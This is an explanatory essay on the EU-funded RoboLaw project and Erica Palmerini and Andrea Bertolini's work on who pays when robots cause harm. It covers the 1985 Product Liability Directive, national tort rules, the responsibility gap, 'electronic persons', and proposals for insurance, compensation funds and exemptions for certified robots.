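# Erica Palmerini and the RoboLaw project on liability for harm caused by robots

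## The RoboLaw project and the liability law it examined

RoboLaw was a research project on the law and ethics of robotics that ran from March 2012 to mid-2014, funded mostly by the European Union. It was coordinated by Erica Palmerini, who teaches private law (the law of contracts, property and compensation between private parties) at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. She and her colleagues asked whether existing European law was adequate for robots, and a large part of that question was who pays when a robot hurts somebody.

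In 2009 engineers and lawyers at Sant'Anna began working together on DustBot, an EU project to build robots that collect sorted rubbish from people's doors. One of the robots, DustCart, worked for two months in Peccioli, a town in the province of Pisa. According to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's press release for RoboLaw's launch, *Arriva il "libro bianco" sul "diritto robotico"*, the trial raised legal questions that had no ready answers: how the highway code classifies such a machine, whether it needs insurance, and who is liable if it does damage.

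Sant'Anna's partners were Tilburg University in the Netherlands, the University of Reading in Britain and a German university, which was Humboldt in Berlin at the launch and Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich by the end. The team included philosophers and engineers as well as lawyers, and it invited insurers, car companies and surgeons to its meetings. The EU contributed 1,497,966 euros, according to LMU's *Project Description*, and Siegel (2014), in *Robot jurisprudence*, puts the total cost at 1.9 million.

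The researchers chose to write about four kinds of robot rather than robots in general. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, Tilburg took self-driving cars, Sant'Anna and Munich took surgical robots, and Sant'Anna alone took robotic prostheses and care robots, which help elderly and disabled people. Three of the four are used in healthcare, where the researchers thought legislation to promote innovation was most needed.

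RoboLaw's final report, *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (the Guidelines), came out on 22 September 2014. Two days later, Palmerini and her colleague Andrea Bertolini, then a postdoctoral researcher in private law at Sant'Anna, presented the results to the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. They wrote a shorter paper for that session, "Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe" (the 2014 briefing). Parliament printed it in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law*, a collection by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014).

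Palmerini edited the Guidelines, and people often cite the whole project under her name, but others wrote most of its work on liability. In the Guidelines, for instance, Maurice Schellekens of Tilburg wrote on the law of self-driving cars and Bertolini on liability for prostheses. According to a note in the 2014 briefing, Palmerini wrote the chapters on Europe's role in regulation, fundamental rights, healthcare robots and human enhancement, and Bertolini wrote the chapter on liability.

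### What liability law is for

Liability law moves the cost of an accident from the victim to someone else. It also gives that party a reason to prevent the accident, because they know in advance that they may have to pay. How well the law does either depends on what triggers the duty to pay.

Under fault liability, a person pays for harm only if they caused it carelessly or on purpose. Under strict liability, they pay even if they took all reasonable care. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, usually an employer for an employee's.

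A made-up example shows how fault and strict liability differ for a manufacturer. Suppose a sensor costs 200 euros per robot and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury that would cause 500,000 euros of harm. The sensor prevents an expected 500 euros of harm, so a careful manufacturer fits it. Suppose also that accidents no sensible precaution would prevent cause an expected 100 euros of harm per robot. Under fault liability, a manufacturer that fits the sensor owes nothing for these accidents, so the victims bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the manufacturer takes the same precaution, since 200 euros is still less than 500, but it also pays for the remaining accidents and adds the expected 100 euros to the robot's price.

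### The 1985 Directive

RoboLaw analysed Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which imposes a form of strict liability on producers in the EU. Under Article 1, its central provision, a producer must pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the producer was not careless. If a robot injures someone without being defective, its producer is not liable under the Directive. The 1985 Directive still governs products marketed up to 9 December 2026, and a new directive will govern those marketed later.

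Article 3 defines a producer as the manufacturer of the finished product, the maker of a component, any company that puts its own brand on the product, or whoever imports it into the EU. Any other supplier, such as a shop, is liable only if the victim cannot identify the producer and the supplier fails, within a reasonable time, to name the producer or its own supplier. For an imported product, the supplier has to be able to name the importer.

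Article 4 puts the burden of proof on the victim, who must show the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. With robots, this is difficult mainly because of how Article 6 defines a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, in view of all the circumstances, including how the producer presented it, what use one could reasonably expect and when it went on the market. A better model that comes out later does not by itself make the old one defective. The test works tolerably for a familiar product such as a kettle, but there may be no settled expectation for a new kind of machine. According to *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (2015), an Italian commentary, the Guidelines raise this problem for self-driving cars, because in 2014 there were no data on how safe such cars were and the only available comparison, with a human driver,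 was a poor one.

Even if the victim proves all this, the producer can avoid liability through one of the defences in Article 7. Two of these defences recur in RoboLaw's work.

- Article 7(d) protects a producer whose product is defective because it complies with mandatory rules from public authorities. The defence is narrow. The rule must have compelled the very feature that caused the harm, and a producer that has merely met a minimum standard, or followed a voluntary one, gets no protection from it.
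- Article 7(e) is the development risk defence. The producer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of marketing, could not have revealed the defect. The yardstick is the most advanced knowledge accessible at that time, so a producer cannot plead its own ignorance or the habits of its industry. Article 15 lets member states abolish this defence, and Finland and Luxembourg did so.

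Article 16 lets member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, provided the cap is at least 70 million ECU (the ECU was later replaced by the euro at one to one). Germany set its cap at 85 million euros. Most countries have no cap, so a producer that sells the same robot across Europe has limited liability for such harm in some markets and unlimited liability in others.

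### National law in the project's inventory

Article 13 of the 1985 Directive lets victims keep their claims in contract and under ordinary national rules. Anyone who wants to sue the owner or user of a robot can rely only on those rules.

RoboLaw's researchers surveyed this law early in the project. Their 259-page inventory, *Robolaw D3.1* (Leenes, Olislaegers and colleagues, 2012), had seventeen authors, including Palmerini and Bertolini. It analysed three case studies under the laws of countries selected from Italy, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, the United States, Japan and China. According to CORDIS, the researchers found no regulation specific to robots in any country they examined. No country treated a robot as a legal person, so a robot could not itself be liable. Liability fell on the manufacturer, owner or user if the robot's behaviour could be traced to them. They were liable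 for fault if they could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did, and strictly liable if the robot came under product liability rules or counted as a dangerous object.

The dangerous-object route helps victims much more under some civil codes than others. Italy's code is generous to them. Under Article 2050, anyone who harms others through a dangerous activity must pay compensation unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid the harm. Article 2051 goes further and makes the person who has custody of a thing liable for the damage it does, unless they prove that a chance event caused it.

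Article 6:173 of the Dutch code makes the possessor of a dangerous movable thing liable when it is less safe than one may expect and this kind of shortfall is known to create a special danger. But if the shortfall is a product defect that already existed when the thing went on the market, an injured person must claim against the producer instead.

German law has no general rule of this kind. Liability normally requires fault under section 823 of the civil code, and strict liability exists only where a statute creates it, as for keepers of motor vehicles and pets. No such statute covers care robots, so someone whose robot knocks over a guest is not strictly liable, as they would be if their dog did it.

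### A care robot knocks over a visitor

Suppose a care home buys a robot that carries meals and steadies residents as they walk. A manufacturer in Asia built it, an importer brought it into the EU and a dealer sold it. The robot turns in a corridor and knocks over a woman visiting her father, and she breaks a hip. Her possible claims are as follows.

| Rule | Whom she can sue | What she must prove | What may defeat the claim |
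|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The carer in charge of the robot, or the home | Carelessness, harm and a causal link | Nobody could have foreseen or avoided the movement |
| Vicarious liability | The home, as employer | A wrong by the carer in the course of work | The carer did nothing wrong; in Germany, also proof that the home chose and supervised the carer properly |
| Custody of a thing (Italy) | The home, as custodian | That the robot caused the harm | A chance event, which may include her own conduct |
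| Dangerous thing (Netherlands) | The home, as business user | That the robot fell short of expected safety, and that the shortfall creates a known special danger | The defect was there from the start, so she must turn to the producer |
| 1985 Directive | The manufacturer or the importer; the dealer only if it cannot name them | Damage, defect and a causal link | Article 7(d) or 7(e), or proof that the defect arose after marketing |

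Which of these helps her depends on why the robot turned. If a carer had switched off the proximity sensor because it kept stopping the robot, the case is easy, because the carer was careless and the home is liable for the carer's conduct. She might also have a claim against the manufacturer, on the argument that staff will predictably switch off an irritating sensor and that a safe design would not let them.

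If instead the sensor came from a bad batch, the carer and the home have probably done nothing wrong, and the 1985 Directive is most useful to the visitor. She can show that the robot fell short of others of the same model, and she need not explain how the fault got past the factory's checks. The development risk defence will rarely protect the manufacturer here, because ordinary testing could have found the fault.

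A claim is hard to win when every part of the robot worked. For example, the robot's software might have adapted over several months to residents who shuffle, then misjudged and hurt a visitor who walked briskly. Nobody was careless, so fault liability gives her nothing, and vicarious liability therefore fails too. To claim against the manufacturer, she has to prove a defect by persuading a court that people are entitled to expect a care robot to handle brisk walkers. She will need experts and the robot's own data to do it. If she succeeds, the manufacturer can argue that the defect arose after marketing, through learning in the home. She can answer that, from the first day, the product had a tendency to learn the wrong lesson. Hers seems the better argument, though a court might disagree. The manufacturer can also invoke Article 7(e) and try to prove that no test known at the time would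 have revealed the problem. Article 7(d) would help it only if a binding rule had dictated how the robot should learn.

In this last version, the outcome depends more on the country than on the robot. In Italy she has a good claim against the home, which had custody of the robot and would struggle to argue that the robot's own behaviour was a chance event. In Germany, if her claim against the manufacturer fails, she may well get no compensation from anyone.

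The inventory had described the problem of proof that arises when nobody directly controls a robot. Damage is then hard to link to anyone's conduct, because hardware, self-learning software, sensors and unpredictable surroundings may all have contributed. CORDIS adds that the same complexity makes liability risks hard for manufacturers to estimate. In the sensor example, the manufacturer knew that the remaining risk came to 100 euros and could add it to the price. A company that cannot tell whether the figure is 100 or 10,000 euros may prefer not to sell the robot.

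The inventory included arguments for both stricter rules to protect victims and milder rules to help producers. Heavy liability for manufacturers, owners or users may make robots safer and so help the public accept them, but it can also make industry and users wary and delay new robots. Light liability could encourage companies to experiment, with eventual gains in fields such as health and transport. CORDIS reports this as reasoning and gives no figures for either effect. At that stage, the researchers advised only that the law should strike a careful balance.

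## Why robots were treated as products, and the dispute over legal personhood

The visitor in the care home can use the 1985 Directive only if the robot that hurt her is a product. Bertolini defended that classification in *Robots as Products*, a 2013 article he published while working on RoboLaw. He was answering lawyers and philosophers who thought that product law no longer suited autonomous, learning machines. Some of them wanted to make robots legal persons, so that victims could claim against the robot itself.

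### The trouble with the word "robot"

Bertolini starts with dictionary definitions of "robot". Merriam-Webster's first definition is a machine that looks like a human being and performs complex acts such as walking or talking, which excludes vacuum cleaners and surgical robots. The Oxford English Dictionary's entry includes the software that search engines use to crawl the web and, in South Africa, traffic lights. Defining a robot as a machine that works autonomously doesn't help either, because a surgeon controls a surgical robot throughout, while a cash dispenser works unattended and nobody calls it a robot.

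He concludes that no definition of "robot" will ever be satisfactory, because the word comes from science fiction and has no technical meaning in engineering or law. He would instead sort machines by their physical form, autonomy, function, surroundings and interaction with people. On this view, there should be no general liability law for robots, and anyone who wants a special rule has to justify it for a particular kind of machine. RoboLaw's researchers studied their four kinds of robot separately for the same reason, according to *RoboLaw*, an article on the robotics news site Robohub.

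### Strong and weak autonomy

People who want new liability rules for robots usually point to the robots' autonomy. Bertolini replies that "autonomy" has two meanings, with very different legal consequences.

A machine with strong autonomy would be a moral agent that is conscious of itself, acts freely and pursues its own ends. The law would then have to treat it as a subject, which has rights and duties, rather than an object. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* illustrates the difference with a cleaning robot that breaks a neighbour's window. The neighbour can sue the robot's owner or maker, who are legal subjects, but not the robot, which is an object. A strongly autonomous robot could own property, compensate its victims and fear punishment, so Bertolini thinks existing liability rules could apply to it much as they do to people.

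No such robot existed, and Bertolini argues that nobody should build one. If engineers let it choose its own ends, they might lose control of it. If they programmed it never to harm people, it would not be free, and so would be a tool again. That last step is doubtful, since parents also try to raise children who will not harm people, and nobody thinks this makes the children tools. But his case on liability requires only that present robots are not moral agents.

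A robot has weak autonomy if it can work unsupervised in a complex environment towards a goal that a person has set. Robot vacuum cleaners and driverless cars are examples. Bertolini compares this with the law of agency, under which one person can make contracts for another. An agent who buys a house for a client may have considerable freedom in choosing and negotiating, but the contract binds the client, who set the goal. Bertolini's point is that the law can attribute the result to whoever set the goal, even if the agent or robot was free to choose the means. He does not claim that a robot is legally an agent, which would require it to be a person.

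Bertolini rejects other lawyers' comparison of robots with animals, whose keepers are often strictly liable. A dog that chases a cat and trips its owner is following its instincts against its training, whereas a robot that misjudges a situation is still carrying out its program, though badly. He accepts that it may sometimes make sense to hold a robot's owner liable, for instance because the owner can easily buy insurance, but not because the robot resembles an animal.

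### The responsibility gap

Machines that learn pose a more serious difficulty for product law. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that they create a "responsibility gap". As Bertolini presents the argument, we can fairly hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine only if the manufacturer controls what it does. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine has this control because it fixes the rules by which the machine operates, but a learning machine can change those rules while it is in use.

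Matthias focused especially on neural networks and genetic algorithms. A neural network stores what it learns by changing itself, so an engineer cannot look up a faulty rule and correct it. With a genetic algorithm, the engineer generates many random control programs, tests them, and recombines the best ones over many generations, but never writes the final program. Matthias concludes that in both cases the programmer has lost control, and that holding the programmer liable would be unjust.

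One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that records how it crossed a type of terrain and uses this to plan its next crossing. If it misjudges the ground and crashes, Matthias would not blame the programmer. Bertolini answers that the rover was doing the job it was built for. Its makers would have given it all the available terrain data and tested it extensively, so its behaviour would be much less surprising than Matthias supposes.

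Bertolini's more general reply is that liability does not require direct control. His main example is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays even if it took every precaution it should have. The usual reason is that the employer profits from the work and should therefore bear its costs. Parents cannot control their children at every moment, yet in 1976 Italy's highest civil court held that a parent away on holiday could be liable for a child's act. Both adults and children are harder to predict than any robot Bertolini could foresee.

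These examples show that the law can make someone pay for conduct they did not control, though it does not always do so. German law, for instance, excuses careful employers and gives parents a similar defence. Bertolini's reply also does not answer Matthias's moral question. Bertolini thinks a company may be the right party to bear the cost of an accident even if nobody there deserves blame.

Bertolini also distinguishes unpredictable behaviour from legally unforeseeable harm. A carmaker can foresee that some pedestrians will step into the road, even though it cannot predict when a particular one will. He reserves "unforeseeable" for risks that no one could perceive with existing knowledge, and for extremely remote uses of the product. On this definition, most of what a learning robot might do wrong is foreseeable.

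### The elevator that strands an executive

Matthias also imagined an elevator that learns when and where people need it, to reduce waiting times. One day, though nobody programmed it to do so, it leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a business meeting.

Bertolini would hold the producer liable. Traffic in a large office building varies, and a conference may bring crowds to one floor for a few days, so the producer should have designed the elevator to recognise exceptional periods and not rely on them too heavily. The producer should also have expected that someone would occasionally need the elevator urgently, and fitted an override.

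Bertolini does not mention that the executive would recover nothing under the 1985 Directive, which covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, but not a lost business deal. The executive would have to rely on contract or national law. Bertolini's argument works better if the person stuck on the 34th floor is having a heart attack and the delay makes the injury worse.

Even then, the elevator is not defective merely because a safer one was possible. Many American courts ask whether the safer design was worth its cost, and Bertolini refers to the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who used it in a negligence case in 1947. A party should take a precaution if

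B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

Suppose an override costs 3,000 euros per elevator. Without it, there is a 1 in 100 chance over the elevator's life that a delay will cause an injury costing 500,000 euros. The expected loss is 5,000 euros, so the producer should fit the override, and an elevator without one has a defective design. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 500 euros and the producer may leave the override out. The comparison should include only the harm that the override would prevent. If it would work in just half of all emergencies, it would save 2,500 euros even at the higher probability, which is less than its price.

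The 1985 Directive's test of expected safety contains no such formula, but Bertolini observes that national courts often apply the test in a similar way. Liability for a bad design then comes close to fault liability, because a producer that took every worthwhile precaution does not have to pay.

The producer of a learning elevator can foresee that it will sometimes leave people waiting, but may not know whether this will injure someone in one elevator out of 100 or one out of 1,000. A court will make its own estimate after an accident. Bertolini sees an advantage in this, because courts can adapt to new technology more easily than a detailed statute, but the producer has to choose a design before it knows the court's estimate.

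### Robots that keep changing after sale

Bertolini argues that the loss of control is "more apparent than real" because most learning takes place before a robot goes on sale. A producer should finish training a neural network before selling it, just as trainers finish training a guide dog before giving it to a blind person. Engineers who use genetic algorithms stop once they have a program that works, and sell that program.

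This is a good answer for a robot that stops learning when it leaves the factory. It also works fairly well for robots that receive updates, as many cars now do, because the producer can test each new version before releasing it. Bertolini gives the example of a robot cook that downloads a recipe. He regards this as running new software rather than learning, and either the programmer or the robot's producer can be held responsible for a fault in it.

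The 1985 Directive fits updates less well than he suggests, because under it courts judge whether a product was defective when it went on the market. If an update introduces a fault three years later, the producer can argue that the robot was safe when sold. The victim might reply that the update was itself a defective product, but lawyers disagreed for decades about whether the Directive covered software supplied on its own.

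Robots that keep adapting in someone's home pose a harder problem still, since the producer cannot test in advance how a robot will behave after six months with a particular resident. Bertolini answers that the producer chose to let the robot change, and should do so only if it can keep the changes within safe limits. The producer of a care robot might let it learn when residents like to eat, for example, but not let it alter its maximum speed or how close it comes to people. This is a good reason to make the producer pay when the limits prove inadequate. But the victim still has to prove that they were inadequate, and the producer can try the development risk defence.

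Bertolini was less confident about this a year later. In his part of the 2014 briefing in the collection by Heusel and colleagues, he wrote that care robots may interact with people in so many ways that some effects will be unforeseeable. The development risk defence, which he had praised in 2013 for making the law flexible, might then protect the producer, and users might struggle to prove that the robot had malfunctioned. He suggested a black box to record what the robot sensed and did, and raised the possibility of making the robot a legal person.

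### Personhood as a practical device

Bertolini had already discussed legal personhood in 2013. He denied that a robot's nature requires it, unless the robot is autonomous in the strong sense. But the law gives companies personality because it is useful, not because anyone thinks they are conscious, and Bertolini accepted that it could do the same for robots. Anyone who proposes this functional personhood has to explain its purpose and show that no other tool would work better. He makes the same distinction in Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics*, where he calls personhood "a possible non-issue".

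He argued that legal personhood, as a response to accidents, would mainly cap liability. A robot has only the money people give it, so those people would still pay for the harm, but only up to the amount they put in. Lawmakers could get much the same result from compulsory insurance or a limit on damages. Personhood might even be worse for whoever funds the robot. Asking whether a robot was careless makes little sense, so the robot would presumably be strictly liable for all the harm it caused, and its funder would lose money in cases where a producer now has a defence.

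In the 2014 briefing, Bertolini nevertheless called personhood "a viable solution" for some care robots. Under his scheme, the robot would start with its own capital, which it could use to meet its obligations and pay compensation. It would also receive a fee for its services. Part of the fee would go to the owner as a dividend, and the rest could pay for any damage. Dividing ownership into shares might make the robot easier to sell. The robot could also enter into certain contracts if expressly authorized.

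Suppose the care home gives its robot 50,000 euros. Residents pay the robot 1,000 euros a month, of which the home takes 700 as a dividend and the robot keeps 300. After three years, the robot has 60,800 euros. It then knocks over the visitor, causing losses of 200,000 euros. She has the advantage of being able to claim without having to identify a careless human, but the robot cannot pay the remaining 139,200 euros. Unless she can also claim from the home or the manufacturer, she bears most of the loss.

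An insurer could pay her in full because it collects premiums on thousands of robots, most of which never hurt anyone. The robot in the example has only the money it holds. Its owner could put in more capital, but that would tie up 200,000 euros per robot to cover an accident that will probably never happen. The robot could also buy insurance, but then it is unclear why it needs to be a legal person. Bertolini added that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

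RoboLaw did not reject legal personhood outright. According to CORDIS, the researchers thought lawmakers could in theory grant it if they worked out how to register robots, how robots could own property and who would represent them in court. They discussed it mainly for robots that might buy food, medicine or bus tickets for the people they look after. Personhood would allow such a robot to make contracts in its own name, which accident insurance cannot do.

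### "Electronic persons"

The idea became politically controversial in February 2017, when the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several ways of handling liability. The last was to create a special legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" and have to compensate for any damage they caused. It also stated that, at least for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

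The European Parliament's reasoning was closer to Matthias's than to Bertolini's. It described the autonomy of robots as purely technological, which is roughly what Bertolini meant by weak autonomy. But it concluded that traditional liability rules would not be enough once robots could make autonomous decisions, and Bertolini had spent most of his article arguing against that conclusion. The Parliament also opposed limiting compensation for injuries merely because a non-human agent had caused them. If lawmakers followed that advice, electronic personhood could not cap liability for injuries, and Bertolini thought capping liability would be its main effect.

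Most press reports of the earlier committee vote led with the one clause on personhood. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called this "a great shame" because the text had much else to recommend it, such as a code of ethics for robot designers.

In April 2018, experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics wrote an open letter asking the Commission to reject electronic personhood. They considered three legal models for it. Robots with the status of natural persons would acquire human rights such as dignity and citizenship. The experts thought the company model would not work because a company needs people to represent and direct it. A trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, would still need a human trustee.

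Bertolini had also rejected the natural-person model, but the objection to the company model does not apply to his care-robot scheme, because the robot has a human or corporate owner who provides its capital and receives its dividends. A better objection is that an owner can give the robot too little capital and leave its victims to bear the loss.

Personhood also had defenders. Bertolini cites a 2012 proposal for an EU policy paper on robotics, by Christophe Leroux and colleagues, which discussed treating robots like corporations. He also cites a 2010 book in which Matthias argued that automata could have rights. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner treated a software agent and the humans it works with as a single hybrid that could have legal personality. Personhood would always give accident victims someone to sue, even if no human did anything wrong. But victims can also claim against an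 insurer or a compensation fund, so this is a weak argument for making robots legal persons.

EU institutions soon dropped the idea. The Commission's AI strategy, published on 25 April 2018, did not mention electronic personhood. In October 2020 Parliament changed its position and declared, in a resolution on liability for AI, that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. That year Palmerini also wrote an Italian article whose title asks whether legal subjectivity for artificial agents is a solution in search of a problem. By 2025, according to Pizzetti's *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, the EU was treating even the most advanced AI systems as products, with different rules for different levels of risk.

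## The 2014 proposals: insurance, compensation funds and exemptions for certified robots

Bertolini thought the 1985 Directive could be applied to robots, but he did not think it always should be. In his chapters of the 2014 briefing, in the collection by Heusel and colleagues, he argues that product liability law does little to make products safer and may keep useful products off the market. For robots worth encouraging, he would rely on technical standards for safety and on insurance or compensation funds to pay victims.

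### The chilling effect

The chilling effect is the delay or loss of a useful technology because producers fear liability costs they cannot predict. In *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015), Maurice Schellekens, who wrote on self-driving cars for RoboLaw, compares two points at which such cars could go on sale. At the earlier point, they cause fewer and less severe accidents overall than human drivers do. At the later point, they match the best human driver, who could not have avoided the accidents that still happen. Schellekens thinks it makes sense for society to admit the cars at the earlier point, but expects manufacturers to wait for something close to the later one. He calls the delay a chilling effect if it comes purely from fear of liability and bad publicity.

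Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and self-driving cars would kill 500. Machines fail in different ways from people, so those 500 might include 200 whom a good driver would not have hit. The switch would save 700 people a year and kill 200 others. The manufacturers could face claims over the 200 but would receive nothing for saving the 700. It is also hard to prove that a car is statistically safer before many people have used it, whereas any court can ask whether a good driver would have braked in time. If manufacturers waited three years for a better car, 1,500 more people would die in the meantime.

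Schellekens's evidence that manufacturers would wait came partly from a RoboLaw meeting with industry in Munich in October 2013. But at the same meeting, a major carmaker's representative said the company would accept complete liability when necessary. Schellekens adds that competition between carmakers could bring the launch forward. CORDIS calls a chilling effect on self-driving cars "a distinct possibility", which fairly describes what RoboLaw had shown.

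### Separating safety from compensation

Bertolini thinks product liability is bad at both deterring accidents and compensating victims. He sees no substantial gain in safety from it, and disputes over a product's design are so complex that much of the money goes on litigation and some victims never sue. He therefore proposes to deal with safety and compensation separately.

Bertolini wanted much more specific safety rules. The EU's medical devices directive covered everything from surgical gloves to exoskeletons, and its machinery directive covered almost anything with a moving part. He wanted the European standards organisations to set detailed requirements for each class of robot and update them often. Producers would have to meet these requirements before selling their robots. In 2014 there was no specific standard for robotic prostheses, although the International Organization for Standardization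 had recently adopted one for personal care robots.

The options for compensation considered in 2014 were exemptions, caps and no-fault funds. An exemption, or safe harbour, frees the producer of a certified robot from liability. The producer can then work out its costs while designing the robot, but the victim gets nothing unless someone else pays.

Article 16 of the 1985 Directive already allows a cap on what the producer pays, but the victim still has to prove the claim. A cap that is too high hardly helps the producer, and one that is too low leaves the victim without full compensation.

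A no-fault fund pays anyone hurt in a defined kind of accident, without proof of fault or defect. New Zealand has the most comprehensive scheme, and Sweden and France have others. Payment is quick and more certain, but usually less than a court would award. The usual objection is that people take less care when someone else bears the cost (moral hazard). Bertolini would counter this with safety standards, administrative sanctions and criminal law.

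### Self-driving cars

Bertolini's first option for cars is compulsory third-party insurance. The owner buys it, and the insurer pays the people the car injures. It is difficult to decide whether the insurer should then be able to recover the money from the manufacturer. Bertolini thinks this would leave most of the chilling effect in place, because the manufacturer would face the same claim from an insurer instead of a victim. He suggests exempting manufacturers whose cars meet the detailed standards and have a certificate to prove it.

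Schellekens would let insurers keep some recourse against manufacturers. Without it, liability law could do nothing about a manufacturer whose car passed every formal test but was still unsafe. He also did not think adequate tests existed. In 2015 the British government chose a code of practice for trials of self-driving cars because certification rules would have been too difficult and slow to write. He hoped insurers would use recourse sparingly, since safer cars reduce their payouts, and would not pursue careful manufacturers that had bad luck. He admitted that some insurers might sue anyway for the money.

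Insurers would probably seek recourse from manufacturers, because an insurer that recovers a million euros keeps all of it, while the benefit of encouraging safer cars is shared among all insurers. Bertolini is therefore probably right that recourse preserves much of the chilling effect. But his exemption for certified robots needs good standards, and Schellekens had strong reasons to doubt that anyone could write them yet.

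The second option is first-party insurance or a no-fault fund. Schellekens thinks the Swedish model deserves serious consideration. Under that model, people in a car claim from that car's insurer and pedestrians claim from the insurer of the car that hit them, without having to establish liability. It also covers owners hurt in their own cars, whom third-party insurance does not cover and who might otherwise sue the manufacturer. Swedish victims may still sue whoever was responsible, but they rarely do because claiming on the insurance is much easier. Bertolini would go further and bar users from suing the manufacturer. He adds that users and producers could share the scheme's cost.

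Such insurance may be expensive outside Sweden, where social insurance pays many accident costs. If a country required it only for self-driving cars, they might cost more to insure than ordinary cars despite being safer.

### Prosthetic hands and the no-fault fund

A prosthetic hand goes everywhere with its wearer, so its producer cannot foresee everything that a failure might cause. Bertolini gives the examples of a wearer who drops something and a wearer who is driving. He mentions Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian with two artificial arms who drove a specially adapted car and died after a crash in 2010. Bertolini uses the case to show what a court might have to decide, without claiming that the arms caused the crash.

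Suppose a company sells 500 prosthetic hands at 20,000 euros each, with a profit of 2,000 euros per hand, or 1 million euros in total. Because of a defect, the grip opens without warning 20 times over the life of these hands. Usually the wearer drops something inexpensive, such as a box of eggs, and the company owes nothing because the 1985 Directive excludes property damage below 500 euros. In one failure out of 100, the wearer is lifting weights at the gym and suffers an injury costing 30,000 euros. In one out of 1,000, the wearer is driving and causes a crash costing 6 million euros.

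If the victims can prove the defect, each failure costs the company an average of 300 euros for gym injuries and 6,000 euros for crashes, so the expected total for 20 failures is 126,000 euros. With a no-fault fund, the company would instead pay a levy of 2% of the price, or 400 euros per hand. The table compares the two arrangements and shows what happens if crashes are ten times as likely.

| | Crash in 1 of 1,000 failures | Crash in 1 of 100 failures |
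|---|---|---|
| Expected liability under the 1985 Directive | €126,000 | €1,206,000 |
| Chance of at least one crash | 2% | 18% |
| Fixed levy | €200,000 | €200,000 |

If crashes are rare, the levy costs the company more on average, but it removes a one-in-fifty chance of owing 6 million euros. If crashes are more common, the expected liability exceeds the company's entire profit. A company with a new kind of hand may not know how common crashes will be, but with the levy it can sell the hand in either case.

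However, the fund takes over the risk. In the second column it collects 200,000 euros, but its expected payout is more than a million if it compensates victims in full. Either someone else makes up the difference or victims receive less. Bertolini suggests that the state could contribute, as welfare policy for disabled people. He prefers a fund to private insurance because there are too few wearers for insurers to offer affordable cover.

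Bertolini's fund would cover all accidents involving a prosthesis, except those that someone caused on purpose or that had a completely unrelated cause. He writes that the producer of a certified device would no longer risk being sued, but he expressly rules out only claims by the user, which leaves unclear whether other people could sue. If a pedestrian hit by the user's car still could, the producer would keep much of its largest risk.

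Bertolini cites Article 4(g) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU ratified in December 2010. The article commits governments to promote research into assistive technology and its availability, with priority for affordable products. He suggests that this may require rules favourable to robotic prostheses, including different liability rules. That reading seems too broad, since the article does not mention liability and governments could comply by funding research or buying prostheses for people who need them. The article better supports the claim that special treatment would be legitimate than the claim that it is required.

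### Surgical robots and care robots

Bertolini worried that patients would blame surgical robots for surgeons' mistakes. Since producers are strictly liable and surgeons are not, suing the producer may look easier even if the robot worked properly. In 2014 only a few companies made surgical robots, and he feared that such claims would keep competitors out.

He would keep fault liability for surgeons and apply the same standard across the EU, because a surgeon in one country might operate on a patient in another. Patients could sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for machine failure, but might lose the right to sue the producer directly. The hospital could then seek recourse from the producer if the robot had malfunctioned.

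This is hard to reconcile with his view that recourse would preserve the chilling effect for cars. The best defence is that a hospital knows more than a patient about what went wrong and will bring fewer groundless claims. The producer would still pay for real defects.

Hospitals and patients both need evidence for this to work. The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, could record every command it received during an operation, but neither the hospital nor the patient normally had direct access to the recording. Bertolini wanted the law to give the recording to any patient who asked. He also proposed a European certificate for surgeons who use robots, because any doctor with access to a robot could operate with it, even without training.

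For care robots, Bertolini recommended data recorders and discussed functional personhood, but was less certain about compensation. If producers' liability is hard to establish, users will probably buy insurance for their own injuries and for harm to others. That would put most of the cost on elderly and disabled people, whom the law may want to protect. A no-fault fund was one alternative, but in 2014 he thought care robots were too varied for a single solution.

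### The American aircraft exemption

Bertolini's main evidence that a liability exemption need not make products less safe comes from the United States. He writes in the 2014 briefing that an exemption for "commercial aircrafts" saved an industry close to collapse without increasing accidents. In his Robohub article, he identifies it as the General Aviation Revitalization Act (GARA).

Bertolini describes the U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* wrongly. The Act bars claims against the manufacturer only once the aircraft is 18 years old, whereas his safe harbour would protect a producer from the day it sold a certified robot. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. The Act covers only aircraft certified for fewer than 20 passengers, and does not apply if the aircraft was on a scheduled passenger flight when the accident happened. People who were not aboard can still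 sue, as can anyone who proves that the manufacturer hid relevant safety information from the regulator and that this contributed to the harm.

The industry was in trouble. Production had fallen to 555 aircraft in 1993, according to Clinton's 1994 statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. Helland and Tabarrok (2008) report in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that production rose substantially after the Act and that lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

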